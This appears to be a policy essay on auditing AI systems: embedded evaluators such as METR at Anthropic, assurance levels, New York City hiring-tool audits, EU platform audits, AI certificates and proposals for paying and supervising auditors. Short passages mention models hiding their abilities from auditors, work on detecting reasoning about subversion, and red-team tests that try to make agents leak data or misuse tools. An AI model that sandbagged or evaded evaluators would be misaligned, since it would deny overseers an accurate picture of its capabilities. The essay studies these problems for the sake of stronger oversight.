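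In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors are stricter, and would generally treat an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client as having a conflict of interest.

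Gyges is right about authority. METR's disclosure lets readers take its social ties into account but does not remove them, and disclosure has often failed to protect people who rely on biased advice. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and publicly disagreed with the company's wording in November. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were confirming what they already believed.

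But METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither case shows whether METR would publish a finding that could prevent a profitable release, or whether the developer would let METR stay afterwards.

Small teams also have less chance of finding a problem. METR had two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to cover a company's computing, staffing, test scores and internal forecasts. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, stressed in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The experiments on auditing AI systems support her, since auditors with generous access still missed many planted faults.

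OpenAI can also influence who does the work, because it must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable because these people will handle valuable secrets and evaluators are targets for attackers. METR disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and that attackers later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But a developer could use the same power to keep out a difficult expert, much as Enron's complaints to Andersen kept out Carl Bass.

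Some evaluators have closer commercial ties to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models. This work can make the models safer, but Goodfire would be in the lawyer's position if it later had to judge them for the public.

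Accenture, a large consulting firm, will evaluate models and safeguards for Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging report about a leading model could hurt that business, just as a strict audit could have cost Andersen its consulting fees. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see and report.

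OpenAI's published protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Transluce will also publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That would help readers distinguish a captured evaluator from an outmatched one, because they would know when an evaluator had asked for important access and been refused.

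### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators' reports would be easier to compare if evaluators stated how much they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company, including its internal use of AI, security and decision-making.

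| Level | What it offers | How feasible it was in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, mostly about particular systems | The peak of current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
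| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The scale is still useful because it shows that even the best audits of early 2026 provided the lowest level of assurance.

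The new arrangements have raised that level somewhat. METR's November assessment had several features of AAL-2, such as interviews and non-public data from across the company, but it examined only one kind of risk and relied on data that Anthropic supplied. METR's continuing access to Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it covers a wider range of risks and METR can choose what to examine. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, because it covers selected tests on a few models and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything more.

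None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-4. Interviews and access to internal tools make it harder for a company to mislead an evaluator, because more people would have to tell the same false story. But Wirecard's partners and trustee did that for years.

AAL-4, the top level of the scale, rules out deception by the company, but the model could still deceive the evaluator. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, auditors had access to the models and still could not tell which ones were hiding their abilities. Apollo Research's pilot addresses part of this problem by examining whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

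Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. METR's judgement about Anthropic's July models appeared almost four months later. If Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, its models had by then made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

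## Required and commercial audits of AI in use

METR and the other embedded evaluators study a few companies that agreed to let them in. An organisation that buys AI is more likely to encounter an audit required by a law or a customer. Two laws have already led to enough published audits for outsiders to judge the auditing. One is a New York City law on hiring software, and the other is the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Under both, the company that needs the audit chooses and pays the auditor.

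### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Many employers use software to score or sort job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids this unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

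The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selected from each sex and racial group, then divides each share by that of the most successful group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if the employer publishes the figure.

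In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test, and two employers with the same software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is hiding its audit, which the study calls null compliance.

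Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. This can be a sensible choice for the employer, because the fine for not posting is at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8, although people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. The employers seem to have done what bond issuers do when they shop for ratings, but they needed only one auditor because they could suppress its report.

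### What the published audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of audits, 116 that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this is compatible with the earlier finding that low ratios were rare.

The reported ratios may also be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio is 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that these applicants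 are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

Some auditors used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Random scores will show little difference between large groups however biased the tool is, so an audit based on them does not test the tool for bias.

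Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor gave "passes" even to tools for which it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor could have been lenient, but its clients may also have chosen not to publish failed audits.

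An auditor can be independent, follow the rules exactly, and still learn very little about the tool. The employer usually rents the tool from a vendor. Neither the employer nor its auditor can normally see the vendor's training data or how the model works, and the law doesn't require them to.

Better data would not solve this, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, illustrates. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered with the agency and 49.8% of those who got jobs. A check of the New York kind would look only at these overall figures and find no bias. But the audit also followed applicants through each stage and found five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. The overall figures did not show these disparities because advantages at one stage had cancelled out disadvantages at another,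 or because averaging had hidden them.

The hospital could have a similar problem if its certifier tested only the payments agent. Suppose a forged email leads a clerk to change a supplier's bank details in the hospital's records. The agent then checks the fraudster's invoice against those records, finds that they match and pays it. The agent has done its job correctly, so no test of the agent alone would have revealed the weakness.

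### A city agency that found one problem in 32 audits

Local Law 144 also relies on DCWP, which could punish employers for bad audits. But DCWP waited for complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

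The agency had also examined 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It fell short more because of poor procedure than a lack of expertise, which was available elsewhere in the city government. Both reviews covered only audits that employers had chosen to post. The inspectors who oversee financial auditors can ask for the auditor's working papers, which is where invented applicants would show up.

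DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It also lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities. These changes should help with bad audits, but they will do less about missing audits while employers can decide for themselves that the law does not apply.

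### Platforms that commission their own audits

The Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves less room for such decisions. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The auditor checks whether the company meets dozens of duties, from handling complaints to reducing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

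Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms would bring their own habits to this work and dilute more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. When the first 19 audits appeared in late 2024, three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had carried out 17 of them.

They were not simply lenient. In the second round, a year later, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Failing a few duties can be enough for that. Where auditors reached a conclusion on a particular duty, it was negative 11% of the time in the first round and 6% in the second. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but its figures show a revealing difference between duties:

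| Duty (second round) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people promptly what happened to the content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess the service's systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors often reported that platforms had failed to send notices on time, which an auditor can check, even though the platforms were paying them. When they had to judge whether a platform had done enough to protect elections, they mostly passed it with suggestions. Moore and colleagues also found bias in accounting experiments when the rules had no clear answer. But an honest auditor with no agreed standard to apply might write the same cautious comments, so we can't tell from the figures whether the auditors were captured or uncertain.

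Auditors also let the platforms define many of the terms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, points out that EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, and that EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook blocked users for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. EY copied the wording of the law into its report, added Meta's definitions where there were any, and never explained why a definition might be inadequate. Similarly, the hospital's certifier could let the developer define a "suspicious invoice" and then confirm that the agent stops every invoice that meets the definition.

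The auditors were particularly reluctant to judge recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, partly because algorithms may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte wrote much the same in other reports. Holznagel argues that the possibility of algorithms not working as intended is a reason to test them. Auditors inspected documents and code, but he found no sign of large-scale tests, such as submitting many complaints and recording the outcomes.

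In the second round of audits, no auditor gave a negative opinion on compliance with the DSA's specific rules for recommender systems. Those rules mostly require a platform to explain its system and offer a version that does not use personal profiles, so compliance is weak evidence that the recommendations are harmless.

### The auditor that X replaced

Auditors often gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the big firms had recommended this approach.

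Holznagel finds no legal basis for it. The DSA tells auditors to assess compliance, and EY itself reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that the auditors feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. If so, they behaved as Cunningham predicted gatekeepers would under threat. The public then gets no independent opinion on the duties most in doubt.

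FTI Consulting, a smaller firm that audited X (formerly Twitter), by contrast gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommender system and advertising contributed to those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but could not produce the assessment.

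X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation. Of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

The DSA allows such a change, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence. X may have had reasons besides FTI's opinion. But any platform can see that it is allowed to replace a critical auditor with one it expects to say less. Like many of the auditors who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study, FTI did what a gatekeeper should do and lost the client. Its report remains public, so the Commission can use it. Albert adds that a British regulator had just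 fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, including by leaving essential data out of its public archive of advertisements. The fine does not show how well BDO audited X, because the Commission had been investigating those duties since 2023 and, by Albert's account, BDO gave no conclusions on duties under investigation. The fine also did not cover systemic risk, so it did not settle whether FTI's criticism was right.

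More decisions like this would let researchers score auditors, much as defaults let them score rating agencies. But by January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations and concluded only three, one with the fine and two with binding promises from the platforms.

### When developers may assess themselves

The EU's AI Act relies much less on outside auditors than the DSA does. For example, it classes hiring software as high-risk but lets the developer check its own compliance. The developer must involve a notified body mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs one, such as many medical devices, or when the AI identifies people by their faces or other physical features and the developer has not followed official technical standards. Even then, according to Terzis and colleagues, the notified body's task is to audit the documents that show compliance. A developer may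 also conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being used in a high-risk area, which gives it some of the discretion that New York's employers have.

A notified body may have assessed the AI in the hospital's scanner. The AI Act does not require one to assess the hospital's payments agent, because the agent neither treats patients nor recognises faces. A board member who has seen the scanner's certificate could easily assume that the agent had to be assessed too.

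American states have concentrated on the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours. Developers can meet these disclosure requirements without hiring an auditor. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

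An incident report reaches the state after something has gone wrong, whereas an auditor might find the weakness beforehand. X's change of auditor suggests that one test of the Illinois audits is what happens when a developer dismisses an auditor after a bad report. The developer gains little by switching if the new auditor has to address the earlier findings. Another test is whether auditors interpret the developer's duties for themselves or rely only on the developer's interpretation, since a developer that writes its own safety framework can make compliance easy by promising little.

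These state laws might not help the hospital. The company that built the hospital's payments agent probably rented the underlying model from a frontier developer instead of training its own. The Illinois audit would cover the frontier developer, but not the company that connected the model to a bank account.

### What a certificate would tell the hospital

Where no law requires an audit, the hospital can demand a certificate before it buys. Developers usually pay for these certificates to win business customers, and the hospital is likely to see three of them in sales pitches.

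ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor might examine the organisation instead of its product because AI systems differ so much between industries that a single performance standard may be impractical, according to *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024). The auditor checks whether the developer has policies, assigns responsibility for risks and follows its own procedures.

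An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report on a service company's controls. The report always covers security, and the developer can add other subjects, such as privacy or "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authorisation). One type describes the controls on a single date, while a more demanding type also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

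AIUC-1 is newer and specific to AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. Assessors review the developer's safeguards and test the agent itself, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools.

| Certificate | What the hospital would learn | What it still would not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 42001 | The developer has a system for managing the risks of its AI | Whether this agent pays fraudulent invoices |
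| SOC 2 | The developer's controls, such as limits on who can see payment data, met the chosen criteria | Whether the agent judges invoices well |
| AIUC-1 | The agent met a standard that includes tests against attack and misuse | Whether it would resist the frauds that this hospital faces, with this hospital's settings |

AIUC-1 is the most relevant to the payments agent because it involves testing the agent. A SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity would address whether payments are accurate and authorised, but a control can work as described while the agent makes poor decisions. For example, an auditor can confirm that the agent always compares each invoice with the supplier's record, as the control requires, and the clerk's false bank details will still get through.

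A certificate also doesn't show how well the agent did. Faveri and colleagues ask whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and there is often no agreed answer. Suppose an agent passed after stopping 98% of the fraudulent invoices in a test. A hospital that receives 200 fraudulent invoices a year, for £20,000 each, could expect to pay four of them and lose £80,000. Its board might accept that loss if the clerks used to lose more, but to make the comparison it needs to know the agent's score and whether the test invoices were as hard to recognise as real fraudulent ones.

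The certifier's own qualifications may also be poor evidence of competence. Faveri and colleagues warned in 2024 that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of people able to do them. Several organisations had begun to train and certify AI auditors, and the researchers feared that these organisations would compete by offering cheaper, quicker courses. A board that checks its certifier's qualifications would then be relying on another certificate that it cannot judge.

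The board can learn more by asking for the evidence behind the certificate. The more demanding type of SOC 2 report lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so the hospital's treasurer can look for a test involving changed bank details. An ISO 42001 certificate has no such list. If the developer has an AIUC-1 certificate, the treasurer can ask which version of the agent the assessors tested, what payment limit it had, and whether they gave it falsified supplier records to read.

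## Proposals for choosing, paying and supervising AI gatekeepers

A hospital treasurer who asks a certifier good questions protects only that hospital. Most reformers would instead change who chooses certifiers, who pays them, who inspects them or what they lose when they are wrong. Hardly anyone has tried these reforms on AI, so the evidence comes mainly from pollution audits, credit ratings and financial audits.

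### Taking the choice and the fee away from the developer

Under the most direct plan, developers pay into a common fund, and an independent body uses it to assign and pay a certifier for each product. The certifier then has little to gain from pleasing the developer, because the developer can't rehire or replace it. The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence for this plan, although it combined assignment and pooled fees with back-checks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that independent selection and payment would be critical for auditing algorithms too.

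Brundage and colleagues list four alternatives to auditee-pays. Each has an attraction and a weakness:

| Who pays the auditor | Why this might reduce capture | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit is too generous | They may refuse to cover risks they cannot price |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer cannot withhold the fee | The pool depends on the regulator's skill and political support |
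| Business customers in regulated or high-stakes fields | They bear the losses | Each would prefer the others to pay |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single developer controls the money | The largest developers may control whoever spends it |

They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no model because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives work. Funding need not be an obstacle, since a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of sales would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million the UK AI Security Institute receives.

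All four proposals address capture, but they do less about a lack of skill. Random assignment could send a product to a certifier that cannot test it. If only three of 12 certifiers know how to test a payments agent, a lottery among all 12 will pick an unqualified one three times out of four. The body that runs the lottery therefore has to decide first which certifiers are qualified, and it needs its own experts to do that.

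### The plan to assign credit raters

The US Congress came close to trying this with credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken on structured securities such as CDOs. A new board made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency that gave each security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings from agencies of its choice.

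The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea, and then to set up an assignment system if it judged that one would serve the public interest. In December 2012, SEC staff published a report that set out the arguments and recommended a public round table, which the SEC held in May 2013. In 2014 the SEC adopted other rules, including one to keep sales considerations from influencing ratings, but it never adopted an assignment system.

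Supporters had argued that assignment would stop issuers from shopping for a favorable first rating and give small agencies a chance to prove themselves. Opponents replied that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating. Assignment proved politically difficult, but nobody ran a trial to test whether it works.

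The worry about guaranteed work is reasonable. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an agency that has already been paid also has no reason to spend money on accuracy. Gujarat addressed this by paying auditors according to back-checks, but a board would have had to wait years to learn which bond ratings were right. An AI certifier's work can be checked faster. If a second team finds an invoice that fools the agent, it can show the first team's mistake the same afternoon.

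### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American financial auditors. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be a non-profit, so that it could move as fast as the private sector, but the government would have the final say on its standards. A separate accreditation programme would grade auditors and endorse them for particular specialities, so that a firm qualified to check a developer's security could not present itself as an expert on deceptive models.

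The case for inspection rests on the finding that auditors subject to PCAOB inspection gave clients more bad news, even though the clients still paid them. Inspection should catch an AI certifier that invents results or skips tests, as BF Borgers did with its audits. It would help less with a certifier that runs every standard test but misses a flaw those tests can't reveal.

Inspectors are also hard to find. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. An inspectorate that hired 50 good people would have to take many of them from the organisations it would inspect.

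Accreditation can exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. New York City requires no licence or credential of the people who audit hiring tools, but the EU's notified bodies must stay independent of the developer and its competitors, and may not do consulting that could conflict with their judgement. Langenbucher proposes these rules as a model for other AI gatekeepers. However, TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it assessed PIP's implants, and this did not ensure that anyone looked at the invoices. EU rules now require notified bodies that assess medical devices to make unannounced visits.

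### Testing auditors with planted faults

An inspector can learn from a certifier's files whether it followed its procedures. To test whether those procedures work, the inspector could give the certifier an agent with a hidden fault and see whether the certifier finds it. Researchers have already built dozens of models with planted faults for auditing experiments.

Such a test measures skill directly, so it is one of the few proposals aimed at outmatched gatekeepers. It needs many faults to be informative. If a certifier finds 14 of 20 faults (70%), its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. A supervisor would need to test each certifier on about 90 faults to tell one that finds 70% of them from one that finds 50%.

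Planted faults could also reveal capture if the certifier did not know about the test. The supervisor would persuade a developer to submit a faulty agent in the ordinary way and pay the usual fee. Suppose a certifier finds 70% of faults when it knows the supervisor is grading it, but reports only 35% of similar faults in ordinary jobs, with the same time and access. Either it searches less carefully when a client is paying or it withholds half its findings, and both are signs of capture. Political scientists used the same method when they posed as customers of company-formation agents.

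People can plant only faults they have thought of, so certifiers would learn to find that kind and might do no better at finding faults that arise by accident during training. A supervisor could reduce this problem by adding real faults discovered after release, using a copy of the model saved before the developer fixed it.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2026), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a much larger role for private firms. Governments would make AI companies buy regulation from government-licensed private regulators. The government would set the goal, such as a limit on how much money AI payment agents may send to fraudsters. Regulators would compete to develop tests and rules that achieve it, and each AI company would choose a regulator and obey it.

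The best argument for private regulators is that they could be more skilled than public ones. Hadfield and Clark point out that legislators and public regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and self-regulation does not hold companies to account. A private regulator can pay high salaries and profit from inventing a better test. If that works, competition would produce gatekeepers that are harder to outmatch.

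One objection is that developers would shop for the most lenient regulator. As with credit ratings, they can find a lenient one even if every regulator is honest, and regulators may become dishonest if leniency attracts customers.

Hadfield and Clark accept that the market needs careful design. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Innovating AI Governance* (2020) quotes their call for a "formal, publicized procedure for regulating the regulator", under which public institutions would oversee the competing regulators. This works well when the government can measure the outcome. If one regulator's clients lose three times as much to fraud as another's, the government can withdraw its licence without understanding its methods. But the procedure is poorly suited to rare disasters, because every regulator has a perfect record until the first disaster happens. The rating agencies before 2008 operated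 in a similar market, with official recognition, competition and rules that created demand for their approval, but nobody withdrew an agency's recognition for being too generous.

A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version. The state would approve private bodies, later called independent verification organisations in the bill, to certify AI models. Early versions would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. Courts have not settled how liability law applies to AI, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, an interview with Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, presents this uncertainty as a serious incentive for companies to join. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promoted the idea.

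This legal protection would attract developers, but it would also make shopping for a lenient gatekeeper more profitable. A lenient certificate would both impress the hospital's board and make it harder for the hospital to recover its money when the agent failed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A compromise would be to withhold the protection from any developer that had hidden an earlier refusal.

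### Government testers

A developer cannot shop among testers if a public body does the testing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies were more involved when the information was sensitive, checking it was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

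Frontier AI meets all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public staff for this.

A public tester does not depend on the developer's fees, and the law can guarantee it access. It may also see classified information about threats that a private firm cannot. But Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their nine cases show only how governments have divided the work, not whether the division was effective. Even in aviation, the American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed because of a system that the regulator had not fully understood.

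Public testers can also miss problems they do not test for. The US government's standards institute regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. Raji and colleagues report that the institute began measuring this only after an outside audit drew attention to the problem, and then found that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. A law that allowed only public testers would have prevented that audit.

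### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress combine public powers with private checks. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or a release.

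The plan would strengthen the evaluators who now work inside AI companies at the companies' invitation. In September, Amodei had compared them to bank examiners, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that examiners are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Legislation could supply those penalties and stop a developer from expelling an evaluator who annoyed it.

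The waiting period addresses the other failure by giving evaluators time. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR needed 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would just fit into 90 days, but that was one risk at one company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and wants a pause and an international agreement. If he is right, evaluators could finish their existing tests in 90 days, but would not have time to develop the new tests they need.

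David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would capture the rule-makers, not that a developer would capture its auditor. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that large companies with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

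His arithmetic is correct. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but half of revenue for one with $10 million. Legislators can avoid much of this burden by exempting small developers, as recent state laws do. But small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter, as safety advocates have long pointed out, according to VandeHei and Allen. The hospital's payments agent may be the kind of custom product Sacks has in mind, and an exemption would leave the hospital to find its own gatekeeper.

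In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei notes that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. Expecting the charge does not answer it. A better answer is that people with no stake in Anthropic also want binding rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, for instance, favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators could accept the five principles and still let others decide the details that would determine whether the law favoured Anthropic: which tests count, who may run them and which companies are exempt.

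### Insurers who pay when the certificate is wrong

An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, and neither the developer nor a public official shares that reason. Suppose 100 hospitals each buy £1 million of cover against payments to fraudsters. The insurer expects to pay out 1% of the cover each year, so it charges each hospital a little over £10,000. If the true figure is 5% but a lenient certificate has hidden this, the insurer loses about £4 million a year. It would be willing to spend £200,000 on an audit that revealed the higher risk. The hospital's board would not have to understand the audit, because a high premium or a refusal to insure would be enough to warn it.

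This addresses capture well if the insurer bears the loss. A firm that sells the policy but passes the risk to others has less reason to be strict. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, though two contributors to their proposal belong to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from the idea.

Insurers can be outmatched too. They usually learn about a risk from past claims, and there are few involving AI agents. The hospital also won't claim for a bad payment it doesn't notice, so the insurer would underestimate the losses that make a certifier necessary. And if all 100 hospitals use the same agent, one new trick could empty their accounts in the same week, leaving the insurer with £100 million in claims and about £1 million in premiums. Insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from policies, which suggests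 that some do not think they can price those risks. An insurer also has no financial incentive to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets, because it would not pay for that part.

### Helping the board to understand the certificate

Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure to make AI gatekeepers easier to judge. Every gatekeeper would publish its general methods and standards. For each client, it would publish only a compact certificate or score showing what it had tested, without revealing how the client met the requirements. Buyers could then compare gatekeepers, developers could prepare for the tests, and gatekeepers could learn from one another.

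She accepts that certifiers would lose trade secrets and that the industry might settle on poor standards too early, but thinks the benefits outweigh these harms. Buyers who can see what a certifier tests are more likely to notice when it has failed. Unless buyers can notice failures, a certifier's concern for its reputation gives it little reason to be strict.

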